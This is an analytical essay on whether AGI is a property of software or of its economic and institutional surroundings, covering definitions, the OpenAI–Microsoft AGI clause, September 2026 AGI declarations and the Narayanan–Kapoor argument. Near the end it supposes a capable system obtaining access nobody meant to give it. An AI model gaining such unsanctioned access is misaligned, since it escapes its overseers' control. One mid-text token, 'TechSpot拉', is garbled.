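# Whether AGI can be a property of software alone or depends on its social and institutional surroundings

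## What AGI is said to be a property of

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means artificial intelligence that can do the whole range of mental work people do, about as well as they do it or better. Narrow programs such as chess engines, by contrast, do one thing. According to *agi (disambiguation)* (Sun, 2025), a history of the term's meanings, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg coined and popularised it in 2002. Goertzel wanted a book title and a shared name for a small, unfashionable community. He recalls in an interview with Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that if you talked about building real thinking machines in the 1990s, "people thought you were a nutcase". The leading AI companies now name AGI as their goal.

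People usually talk about AGI as something a laboratory could build and then have. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that AGI, on its best-known definition, describes the state of the world, so testing an isolated piece of software for it is a category error.

### Model, harness, system, surroundings

Fried (2026), in *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that OpenAI says its GPT-6 Astra can draft a tax return from a W-2, the wage statement that American employers issue each year.

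The *model* is the trained network, a very large set of numbers called weights. Alone, it turns one string of text or images into another. It cannot open a file or remember last year's client. The *harness* is the code, prompts, memory and tools around the model that let it act. Here, the harness fetches the wage statement, shows it to the model, and turns the model's output into keystrokes in the tax software. The model and harness together make up the *system*.

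The *surroundings* are everything outside the system that the job depends on. For the tax return, they include an employer who got the W-2 right, a tax authority that accepts electronic filing, rules on who may prepare returns for money, and a taxpayer who signs the return and answers for its errors. The same system will finish the job where the authority accepts electronic returns and get stuck where it requires paper. The dispute about AGI is a larger version of the question of whether the system is less able in the second place or equally able in worse surroundings.

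### Three families of definition

There are dozens of definitions of AGI, and they differ in where one would have to look to find out whether it has come.

Some writers focus on AI's effects on the world. Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist and writer on AI risk, prefers the term "transformative AI", meaning AI that brings on a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, even if it lacks many human abilities. Nils Nilsson, an AI pioneer, proposed an "employment test" that measures progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can acceptably perform. His test fits this group less neatly because what a machine can do seems to be a fact about the machine, although whether it performs a job "acceptably" also depends on whoever has to accept the work.

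Other definitions concern a system's internal workings. Goertzel's original definition, which Sun quotes, requires "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" and the ability to learn to solve new problems. Nobody has a reliable way to detect self-understanding by looking inside a network, so people who care about internal workings usually infer them from the system's behavior.

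The largest family of definitions is based on behaviour in controlled tests. In 2008, Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter characterised intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They left out inner mental processes because a machine might reach the same goals by other means. François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI puzzles, measures how efficiently a system picks up new skills, given its prior knowledge. The puzzles are meant to be easy for people, hard for computers and resistant to memorisation. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" paper ranks systems by tiers of human skill and, according to Sun, explicitly does not require real-world impact. Some researchers reduce AGI to a single score.

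Definitions by internal workings and by test behaviour both treat AGI as a property of the system, even when their adherents disagree bitterly about whether it has arrived. For example, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language", because predicting text forces a model to acquire broad knowledge of the world. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, replies in effect that a truly intelligent system would need to read far less and would learn far better. It is less clear where definitions by effect locate AGI, and the best-known definition seems to be one of them.

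### The charter definition and its two readings

In the charter it published in April 2018, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

A definition of AGI as "systems" that "outperform" people at most work can be read in two ways. On one reading it describes the systems, and "outperform" refers to what they are able to do, just as a car can be said to outrun a horse even while it is parked in a garage. On the other reading it describes an economy. Work takes place in firms, hospitals and courts, among customers and under rules, so a system outperforms people at most work only if it is doing most of the work in those places, and doing it better than people do.

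The two readings of the charter definition can give different answers about the same software. Suppose two countries have identical systems, but one lets the system file tax returns, prescribe medicines and approve building plans, while the other forbids all three, along with much else. If the definition is about systems, AGI exists in both countries or in neither, but if it is about economies, AGI may exist in only one.

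The phrase "economically valuable" also complicates the definition, because the value of work depends on what people will pay for it. They will pay much less for a tax return once a machine can produce one for pennies. A system that begins to outperform humans at some tasks may therefore change the list of tasks it is judged on.

OpenAI has described AGI in several ways. A year after the charter, OpenAI (2019) described it as a system that could learn a whole subject "to the world-expert level", and master more subjects than any one person could. A third description, in *Our vision for the future of AGI* on the company's website, is "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Neither of the last two descriptions refers to the economy, and a system could meet either one in a laboratory.

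### Ryle's visitor

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the idea of a category error to the charter definition. The best-known illustration of the idea comes from the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle imagined a visitor to Oxford or Cambridge who sees the colleges, libraries, playing fields, museums, laboratories and offices, and then asks where the university is.

The university is the way the parts the visitor has already seen work together, not another building. The visitor has put "university" in the same category as "college", and a longer tour would not correct that mistake. Ryle was criticizing the picture of the mind as a second, ghostly thing inside the body, but his diagnosis has since been applied much more widely.

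For AGI, the relevant form of the mistake is ascribing to a thing a property that things of its kind cannot have. This differs from getting a fact wrong. "The library opens on Sundays" may be false, but it could be true of a library, and a visit would settle it. Inspecting a university library cannot settle how good the university's degrees are, because libraries do not award degrees. If AGI likewise belongs to a larger institution and not to the software within it, then a laboratory that tests its software for AGI is examining the wrong kind of thing.

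Someone who calls a laboratory test for AGI a category error can still believe that AGI will come and that the software is important. A university is real even though it is not any one of its buildings, and it still needs a library.

### The clause in the Microsoft contract

The question took on practical importance when two companies wrote the term "AGI" into a contract. In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI announced that it would cover its costs by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as the preferred partner for commercialising them. Fortune (2019) reported that the arrangement covered any technology "short of A.G.I.", and quoted OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, who explained that the licences were meant to fund the building of AGI. Microsoft's commercial rights would not extend to AGI itself, but the announcement contained no test for determining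 when AGI had been reached.

Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the clause's wording over the years and quotes a December 2024 report by the news site The Information on a later test of a kind, set in an undisclosed 2023 agreement. Under that agreement, AGI would arrive only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

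This at least yields a number, but it is a strange measure of intelligence, because what a system can earn depends on its customers, its rivals and its electricity bill. A cheaper competitor could push OpenAI's software back below the threshold even if the software's weights stayed the same. The clause also gave OpenAI a motive to declare AGI early and so end Microsoft's rights, as Sun notes many people suspected.

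The companies rewrote the arrangement on 28 October 2025. From then on, an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. A good deal still hung on the answer, as OpenAI (2025) set out:

- OpenAI would go on sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
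- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and the exclusive place of OpenAI's programming interface on Microsoft's Azure cloud, would last until AGI.

Microsoft's rights to models and products now ran through 2032 and covered models built after AGI, so part of the deal already depended on a fixed date instead of on AGI. In its public statement, OpenAI did not name the panel's members or give any criteria. With only the charter to guide them, the members would have had to choose between examining a piece of software and examining an economy, which require different experts.

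In February 2026 the companies affirmed, in a joint statement that Willison quotes, that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for establishing it had not changed. On 27 April, before any panel had to choose, they replaced the trigger with dates, which anyone can verify. Microsoft's licence to models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's revenue-share payments continue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). The announcement does not contain the term AGI. Both Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026), which analyses Microsoft's business for its customers, took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the clause was gone.

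### The declarations of September 2026

Four months after the term lost its contractual force, people began to announce that AGI had arrived. On 3 September 2026 Brockman, by now OpenAI's president, presented GPT-6 Astra to reporters. Fried reports that when asked whether Astra could mark the arrival of AGI, Brockman answered, "I think it might be about this model," and closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Brockman called it "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun, and said that AGI had come in bits and pieces rather than in the single big moment Brockman once expected. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) relays a blunter remark reported by the Washington Post: "I think we're there." Brockman added that readers could decide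 for themselves.

This was a personal view, and Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, pointed out that the company was not officially calling Astra AGI. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that no contractual trigger depended on the term anymore and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Siegler added that AGI had become a marketing term.

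The press did not agree on what Brockman had claimed. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, compared the remark with the charter's wording about economically valuable work. Constantin measured it against "generally smarter than humans". Forlini recalled a stricter version of the charter, in which AGI does *all* economically valuable work at least as well as people. These three standards appeared in the press on the same day, and a system might easily meet one and fail another.

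On 6 September, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote on the social network X: "From ChatGPT to o1 to Astra in 4 years. AGI has arrived." Revell (2026) reported the declaration in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, and Duprey (2026) printed the full post in *Jensen Huang Declares “AGI Has Arrived”*. In the rest of the post, Huang congratulates OpenAI and says that more than 100,000 Nvidia processors are behind Astra, with another 400,000 on the way. It was his second such declaration of the year, after one in March that cited the popularity of AI agents. TechSpot拉 noted his commercial interest in the title of its report, *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*.

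On an earnings call eleven days before the post, Huang had said that AGI was already here "for many tasks", but that such milestones were "kind of senseless at this point". Huang said that what mattered to the industry was that AI was doing useful and profitable work. This comes close to replacing a question about software with one about the economy.

In September, by contrast, the discussion was about the software. Brockman based his case on Astra's skill at operating a computer, while Huang's post emphasised the hardware that trained it. On launch day, OpenAI gave only a limited set of organisations access to Astra. That restriction is irrelevant to whether Astra is AGI if the charter definition is about what a system could do, but if the definition is about what systems are doing across an economy, Astra could not have met it that day, however good it was.

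According to the system view, AGI is a property of a software system, whether or not anyone deploys it. According to the joint view, AGI is a property of the system together with the social and institutional surroundings in which it works, so no one could establish AGI by examining the system alone. An intermediate position is that surroundings matter, but a capable enough system would adapt to them itself, much as a capable new employee does.

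## The view that AGI is a property of the system

Holders of the system view distinguish what software is able to do from what laws, customers and hospital managers let it do. Similarly, a surgeon who moves to a country that does not recognise her licence is not allowed to operate there, but she still knows how.

### Potential and deployment

"Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, turned this view into a formal scheme. It reviewed nine earlier definitions of AGI and proposed a grid instead of a single threshold.

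One dimension of the grid is generality. A narrow system does a bounded task or set of tasks, while a general one does a wide range of mental tasks, including learning new skills. The other dimension is performance, measured against adults who already have the relevant skill. For example, a system's English prose is compared only with the prose of people who are literate and fluent in English.

| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems in 2023 |
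|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none |
| Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | none |
| Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none |

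A general system qualifies for a level when it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023 ChatGPT wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level, but Morris and colleagues rated it Emerging because it did worse on most other tasks, including mathematics. They thought Competent came closest to what most people had meant by AGI, and they placed OpenAI's charter definition two levels higher, at Exceptional.

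The paper also sets out six principles for a good definition, and the fourth, "Focus on Potential, not Deployment", states the system view plainly. Once someone has shown that a system can do the required tasks well enough, it is an AGI, whether or not anyone uses it. Morris and colleagues distinguish a machine that has replaced a certain share of human labour from one that could. To find out whether a machine has replaced labour, one has to release it, and the result then depends partly on lawyers, regulators and the public, whose decisions reflect the society much more than the machine. Morris and colleagues therefore count the charter definition's implied need for deployment as a weakness.

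Another argument for the principle, and perhaps the best one, concerns safety. Some of the abilities that a developer would want to test for are dangerous, such as deceiving people or doing advanced biochemistry. Morris and colleagues note that testers can examine these abilities in a sealed-off environment as long as the benchmark does not depend on deployment. If AGI were defined as something that happens in an economy, a government could learn that a system was AGI only after someone had released it.

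"Levels of AGI" still allows that surroundings affect results. It rates DALL-E 2, an image generator, as Expert, but says it might be only Competent in practice, because most people could not write the prompts needed to get its best results. Skilled prompt writers were selling theirs in online marketplaces. The paper also leaves autonomy out of its grid. Greater capability "unlocks" more independent ways of using a system, but people choose among them and may have good reasons to choose less autonomy, as in a driving test, where the learner must drive even if the car could drive itself perfectly.

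The DALL-E 2 case complicates the principle somewhat. Morris and colleagues concluded from it that benchmarks should approximate performance in real use rather than under ideal conditions. Potential then means potential under realistic conditions, which someone has to specify. Morris and colleagues did not specify them. They provided no benchmark and declined to say what percentage of tasks a system must pass.

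### What later work at Google DeepMind added

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) supplies part of the missing procedure. It divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generating outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

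For each faculty, testers would give the same private tasks, instructions and tools to the system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The resulting profile would show, for each one, what percentage of people the system outperforms. A system below the human median on even one faculty will probably struggle with some real-world work, and one above the median on all ten will probably do well in many settings. So far this is mostly a plan, and Burnell and colleagues acknowledge large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

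They also chose to test the whole system, built-in tools included, because developers often do not disclose how the parts fit together and because people do not use the model alone. They acknowledge that this makes the intelligence testers attribute to a model depend on its harness, which they compare to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. A system that can search the web will also pass a history quiz without remembering any history.

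The human side of the comparison has a similar problem. In *From AGI to ASI*, another Google DeepMind paper, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use "AGI" for a system about as intelligent as a single median human, and treat legal and regulatory constraints as a separate subject. But people with better schooling and tools can do more, so "human level" keeps moving. In the extreme case, humans could pass any test by building a superintelligence and asking it for the answer. Genewein and colleagues deal with this by fixing dates: AGI means matching today's typical individual, and superintelligence means outdoing tens of thousands of experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. This is a sensible fix, but it amounts to conceding that the human standard can't be stated without mentioning people's surroundings.

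### A score out of one hundred

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) went furthest in reducing the system view to a single number. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they borrowed from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists built over decades by giving people many different mental tests and working out statistically which scores rise and fall together. Most major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now draw on the theory.

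Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten broad abilities from the theory and gave each a maximum of ten percentage points. The AGI score is the sum, and 100% means AGI.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
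| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The domain of on-the-spot reasoning, for example, is worth ten points. Four are for induction, which means finding the rule behind a pattern. Deduction is worth two points, and so is theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know. In a sample question, a shopper takes a can of Pringles with mouldy chips inside to the till, and the system has to say whether she is likely to know about the mould. Planning is worth one point, and the sample task is to plan a fourteen-day trip to three cities with limited flights and a friend to meet on certain dates. The last point is for adaptation, which testers can measure with a card-sorting game in which the player must infer the rule from feedback on each attempt.

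GPT-4 scored zero in this domain. GPT-5 scored seven points, with full marks for deduction, theory of mind and planning, half marks for induction and none for adaptation.

Nothing in the scheme refers to an employer, a law or a customer. A tester with access to the system could work through the whole list in an office. The total is approximate, because Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, and people grade the answers by hand. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders may arrive at different scores. Newer models have since overtaken the ones they scored, but researchers still use those scores. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) takes its machine scores from the same table.

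Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, criticizes the equal weights, asking whether a system that retains nothing from one session to the next can be generally intelligent, however many points it scores elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves acknowledge that a system with no long-term memory storage could score 90% and still suffer from "a form of 'amnesia'", so they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

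The objection is weaker against the definition than against the score. Only 100% counts as AGI, so a zero in any domain rules it out whatever the weights are. The weights affect how close a system appears to be, and Reynolds has a good case there, because 90% sounds close to AGI. But requiring 100% sets a standard that many well-educated adults would not meet. Hendrycks and colleagues say that this score represents someone with mastery across every tested dimension, including rhythm and musical judgment.

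Hendrycks and colleagues agree with Burnell and colleagues that AGI is a property of the system, but the two groups disagree about where the system ends. Hendrycks's group regards web search and very long inputs as "capability contortions", workarounds that disguise an absent memory. Burnell's group would test the system with its built-in tools in place. An assistant that keeps good notes on its users might therefore earn credit for memory under Burnell's scheme but very little under Hendrycks's.

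### The claim that it has already arrived

Four months after GPT-5 scored 57%, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in a *Nature* comment that current language models already have human-level general intelligence.

They start from a common informal definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They then remove demands that no individual person meets. According to Johnson, who wrote the University of California's account of the comment, they hold that general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every field, a human-like way of thinking or superhuman ability. They rank the evidence in three tiers:

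- The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation, roughly what Alan Turing's imitation game tests.
- The expert tier includes gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- The superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries, which very few people ever make.

Chen and colleagues judge that the best models pass the lower two tiers. People infer intelligence in one another from conduct and conversation, without inspecting each other's brains, and usually on much weaker evidence than we have for these models. Chen and colleagues think fairness requires the same standard for machines.

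Much of Chen and colleagues' comment answers objections. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, lists many of them, and readers quote several of the replies below the post. Chen and colleagues answer the objection that models have no body by pointing out that Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. They answer the objection that models do not set their own goals by citing the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. They accept that models make things up, but note that people have false memories. They also accept that models need far more examples than a child does, but reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given strength plays as well as one who took a single year.

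The chess reply does not quite work, because many definitions of general intelligence, including that of Morris and colleagues, cover the ability to learn new skills. Under these definitions, how fast a system learns directly affects what it can do with the next unfamiliar task. The reply would be enough if general intelligence were a fixed set of skills and it did not matter how a system acquired them.

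Chen and colleagues also reject commercial standards. Johnson reports that they see speed, efficiency and profit as possible products of general intelligence, not as part of it. This is the system view in its unqualified form. It also explains why *Turing cycles* (2026) faults the four for slipping from "general intelligence" to "AGI". A reader could accept everything they say about general intelligence and still deny that AGI has arrived in the charter's sense, because the charter defines AGI in terms of work.

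A more fundamental reply appeared in *Nature* itself. In *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) argues that Chen and colleagues should not treat both people and models as black boxes and judge them by their output, because only the human mind is a black box. Engineers built language models and know that they work by statistically predicting the next piece of text. Vannacci says this mechanism already explains the models' behaviour, so there is no need to add intelligence to the explanation. On this view, establishing AGI would require behaviour that the known mechanism could not fully explain.

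The philosopher Tim Maudlin argued in the comments at Daily Nous that how a system produces its answers is relevant evidence of whether it is intelligent. A large enough look-up table could in principle give all the right answers, but nobody would call it intelligent.

Maudlin's point seems right, and it is a problem for anyone who thinks that behaviour settles the matter. Vannacci's test is harder to accept. The mechanism of any computer program accounts for all of its behaviour, so no program could pass, even though Vannacci allows that AGI is possible in principle. Humans would also fail the test if neuroscientists one day explained human behaviour completely in terms of neurons, yet nobody would conclude that humans had never been intelligent.

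Both sides of this dispute, though, locate AGI in the system. Neither looks at the economy, since Chen and colleagues look at the system's behaviour and Vannacci and Maudlin look at its workings.

AGI can be a property of the system even if people who hold that view examine similar models and reach different verdicts, because a property can have a vague border. Baldness, for example, is a property of heads, although nobody can say which hair makes the difference. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has compared AGI to a region whose borders blur only as one nears it. In 2010, a machine with the abilities of an educated adult and a machine that could pass for human in conversation were both so far off that a forecaster lost little by treating them as the same thing. They have turned out to be years apart. Because the border is vague, a bare announcement that AGI has arrived carries little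 information.

### The trouble with a list of valuable tasks

People who hold the system view often add that economic definitions cannot be tested. The computer scientist Julian Togelius makes this complaint most fully, although he does not side with them. In *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading* (2025), he argues that people should drop the term "AGI" altogether.

He begins with the best economic definition he can construct: AGI would be a system that can do, say, 90% of economically important non-physical tasks with very little instruction, at a speed, cost and quality that compete with an average professional. He objects that which tasks are important depends on the technology of the day. Monks once copied manuscripts, and people once earned a living as typesetters and spellcheckers. Machines took over these tasks and people found other work. Read literally, he says, the definition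 implies that civilisation has already reached AGI several times.

Togelius considers two ways to repair the economic definition of AGI. The first is to count only the tasks that were valuable at a fixed time, such as January 2025. He finds this workable but disappointingly short-lived, because AGI would mean something else a year later. The second is to include every task that will ever become valuable after the system arrives. He argues that nobody could test this, because society would have to change for decades before anyone could tell whether the system had kept up.

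Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that the charter's definition is impossible to assess, because a tester would have to keep up with an ever-growing set of tasks.

Freezing the list looks like a better answer than Togelius allows. Statistical offices measure inflation with a basket of goods that they revise periodically, and the price index is useful even though people no longer buy the same goods as in 1960. "AGI relative to the work of 2025" would be a clumsy term, but testers could check whether a system meets it. Genewein and colleagues already do something similar by tying human ability to a date.

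The objection also applies if the charter is about what systems are able to do, as Morris and colleagues would prefer, because someone must still list the economically valuable work, and that list comes from the economy. Cognitive definitions avoid this problem, but they leave open some of the other questions Togelius raises, such as how much preparation and prompting a system may have before the test, and how much it may cost to run.

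### A capable system in an unchanged economy

On the system view, an AI that scores 100% on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues could exist for five years without much change in employment, output or office life. Hendrycks and colleagues state that their score does not directly predict automation or economic diffusion. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) likewise treats generality as insufficient for broad social change, which also requires the technology to keep improving, spread throughout the economy and lead to complementary inventions.

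People who define AGI by capability have usually expected it to have large effects. Morris and colleagues wrote that Competent AGI might bring rapid societal change, and they associated Expert AGI with mass displacement of labour. If systems reached the required capability without large effects, people who hold this view would have to explain why.

The tests may have left out something that jobs require, in which case the laboratory would have announced AGI based on an inadequate test. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not yet shown how each faculty relates to practical work, and they insist that cognitive tests are no substitute for trying a system out in the job itself.

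Cost is another possible explanation. The ten domains include speed but not price, so a system could match an accountant in all ten and still cost more than the accountant. This explanation would not hold for long if current trends continue. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1,000 in ten years.

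The remaining explanation is that the system is able and affordable, and people have not let it do the work or have not reorganised the work around it. A defender of the system view can accept this and still call the system AGI, just as a surgeon without a licence is still a surgeon. But if this is the usual explanation, AGI could arrive many years before its economic effects, and knowing when it arrived would not help much in predicting when those effects will appear.

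## The view that AGI describes the world and not the software

Narayanan and Kapoor see this gap between arrival and effect as a reason to stop treating AGI as something a laboratory could announce. They made their case in May 2025, soon after OpenAI released o3, a model that could search the web and use software tools while reasoning. The economist Tyler Cowen thought o3 was AGI. Ethan Mollick, a business professor, called it "jagged AGI", meaning its abilities were very uneven. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that this belief was not crazy, but that it had more to do with the term "AGI" than with o3.

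Narayanan and Kapoor asked readers to imagine a much better system of the same design. It always finds the right web page and downloads any program it needs, so when asked to play chess, it fetches a chess engine and wins. This system would arguably meet several definitions of AGI, but it would fail at plenty of ordinary work and could not learn a new skill from experience without retraining. Sixteen months before the declarations of September 2026, they pointed out that the system's maker would have strong commercial reasons to call it AGI. In their view, such a declaration would give businesses and governments no reason to change their plans.

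The Manhattan Project had a goal that everyone could recognise. The explosion left no doubt that the bomb worked, and its use helped to end the war quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that, by contrast, nobody would be able to point to the moment AGI arrived, and that its economic effects would take decades.

### The argument, premise by premise

The part of their case that concerns the charter definition runs roughly as follows:

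1. AGI matters because of its effects on the world.
2. The definition that captures those effects is the charter's, on which AI outperforms people at most economically valuable work.
3. Whether AI outperforms people at their jobs depends on complementary innovations, such as new products, training and ways of organising work, and on how far people choose to integrate AI into their institutions.
4. Those innovations and choices are not part of the software.
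5. So AGI, on this definition, is a fact about the state of the world.
6. So it is a category error to test an isolated system for it in a laboratory.

The first premise expresses an interest that not everyone shares. Chen and colleagues, for example, want to know whether machines have general intelligence, not whether they make a profit. Narayanan and Kapoor are open that they study AI's impacts, and that they set aside definitions based on a system's internal workings because they do not care about those workings for their own sake. A philosopher of mind who does care about them need not accept the first premise, and the rest of the argument then does not apply to her.

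The second premise depends on the economic reading of the charter. If the charter is about what systems are able to do, the conclusion follows only with a further argument that this ability cannot be described without reference to a setting.

Narayanan and Kapoor also state the third premise more cautiously than their conclusion might suggest. They say that AGI in the charter's sense has *at least as much* to do with innovation and integration as with the AI. This leaves the software a large role, so it supports the joint view but not the idea that the software is a minor detail.

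Narayanan and Kapoor call the charter definition potentially very useful but reject it for practical purposes, because anyone applying it would have to wait for diffusion, the slow spread of AI through the economy, to finish. They consider the alternatives no better. Nobody can reliably observe a system's internal workings, and when a benchmark defines AGI, developers build systems that beat the benchmark but may not be useful for much else. Narayanan and Kapoor think no definition can both capture what matters about AGI and be applied on the day a system is released. They do not propose a way to test systems and surroundings together, and would rather people stopped treating AGI as a milestone.

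### The medical researcher

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is a medical researcher. Suppose a system reads everything ever published about a heart drug, spots a dose that nobody has tried, designs a trial and writes the statistical plan, all better than any cardiologist could. The next step is to give the drug to several thousand people, which the system can do on its own only if society allows AI systems to run large experiments on human beings. Narayanan and Kapoor say that society shouldn't and won't allow this, so no AI system can perform the function of a medical researcher, whatever its capabilities.

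The example is a good one because what is missing is clearly outside the software. More training or a better harness would not supply it. A legislature could supply it without changing the code, and could take it away the following year.

Human researchers, however, cannot experiment on people on their own authority either. They need approval from an ethics committee, consent from their patients and usually a hospital. If the committee turns down a cardiologist's trial, we still say that she knows how to run one, just as we say that the surgeon whose licence is not valid abroad still knows how to operate. But the cardiologist can revise her plan and apply again, while the system has no standing to apply.

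Whether a system meets the charter's definition also depends on the word "autonomous". Suppose a professor signs the forms and is responsible for the patients' safety while the system does everything else. The system does not meet the definition, because it is not working autonomously, yet most of the professor's old job has disappeared. The definition is supposed to capture AGI's effects, so anyone who cares about AGI for those effects should want it to include this case.

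Finally, the charter requires AI to outperform people at *most* valuable work. AI could do that even if it were barred from one occupation, and much medical research doesn't involve giving anyone a drug. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their example may be extreme, but say that similar bottlenecks arise in virtually every job. Their argument depends on this empirical claim about laws, firms and infrastructure, which reasoning about categories cannot establish.

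### What AGI is, and when anyone could know

Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that people could recognise AGI only in retrospect. This could be true even if AGI were not a fact about the world, because a property of an object itself can take a long time to confirm. Whether a bridge will stand for a hundred years depends mostly on its steel and concrete, but engineers may have to wait a hundred years to be certain. AGI could also be a fact about the world that people recognise promptly, just as the unemployment rate is a fact about a whole economy that statisticians publish every month.

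They have two reasons for the claim about knowledge. First, whether a system transforms the economy depends on what people do with it after its release, so on release day there is nothing yet to know. Second, they think nobody can answer in advance even the narrower question of whether the system could in theory automate real jobs, because nobody can build a convincing enough imitation of the messy places where people work.

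Better test environments should help somewhat if the problem is that current ones imitate the world poorly, though no test will help if the outcome is open. Narayanan and Kapoor's own research seems to assume that better tests can help. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which they wrote after the release of GPT-5, describes a plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into an early warning system. It would show when agents cross the capability thresholds for transformative effects in particular fields. They regard crossing these thresholds as necessary for such effects but not always sufficient. Narayanan's team has also tested agents outside the laboratory by having them build an app and upload it to Apple's App Store.

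Anyone who gives the second reason also concedes something to the system view, because saying that we cannot find out what a system could do in theory assumes that there is a fact about what it could do.

The guide goes further and says that people may not know whether AGI has been built even after the fact, partly because the concept is so imprecise. This is plausible if "AGI" is left as vague as it usually is, but much less plausible if the charter definition is read economically. If AI were doing most of the valuable work in a country, and doing it better than people, this would presumably show up in the employment and output figures eventually.

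### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor also think discussions of dangerous AI constantly confuse capability with power. They define *capability* as the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly and *power* as the ability to modify the environment.

They take as their example Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who avoids the term AGI and writes about "powerful AI" instead. Amodei's description begins with capabilities, such as proving unsolved theorems, writing very good novels and producing difficult software from scratch. It then adds taking actions on the internet, ordering materials, directing experiments and giving people instructions. These are forms of power, and they depend on how people have arranged the system's environment. The system needs an internet connection, an account with a supplier and people who will follow its instructions.

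Narayanan and Kapoor call capability an *intrinsic* property of an AI system, so their position is narrower than the slogan that AGI is never a property of software. If someone defines AGI as a capability, as Morris and colleagues do, then on Narayanan and Kapoor's own terms it is no category error to say that a system has it or to look for it in a laboratory. They object to that kind of definition because the link between such a property and any effect on the world is weak.

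The two camps therefore agree more than they seem to. Morris and colleagues likewise separate a system's capability from the autonomy people give it. The camps disagree about which of the two should be called AGI. The dispute is partly about words, but it has practical consequences because governments and investors act on the term.

The distinction mixes description with recommendation. The guide says that many limits on the power of AI systems "are (and should be)" external to them, so that a system could not remove the limits by improving its own design. The medical researcher example likewise claims both that we shouldn't give an AI system free rein over patients and that we won't. But people often do things they shouldn't. If a hospital chain gave a system that freedom, the system would have the power that Narayanan and Kapoor want to withhold, and their argument about categories would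 not protect the patients. A capable enough system might also obtain access that nobody meant to give it, in which case its power would depend on its capability.

### The earlier argument about safety

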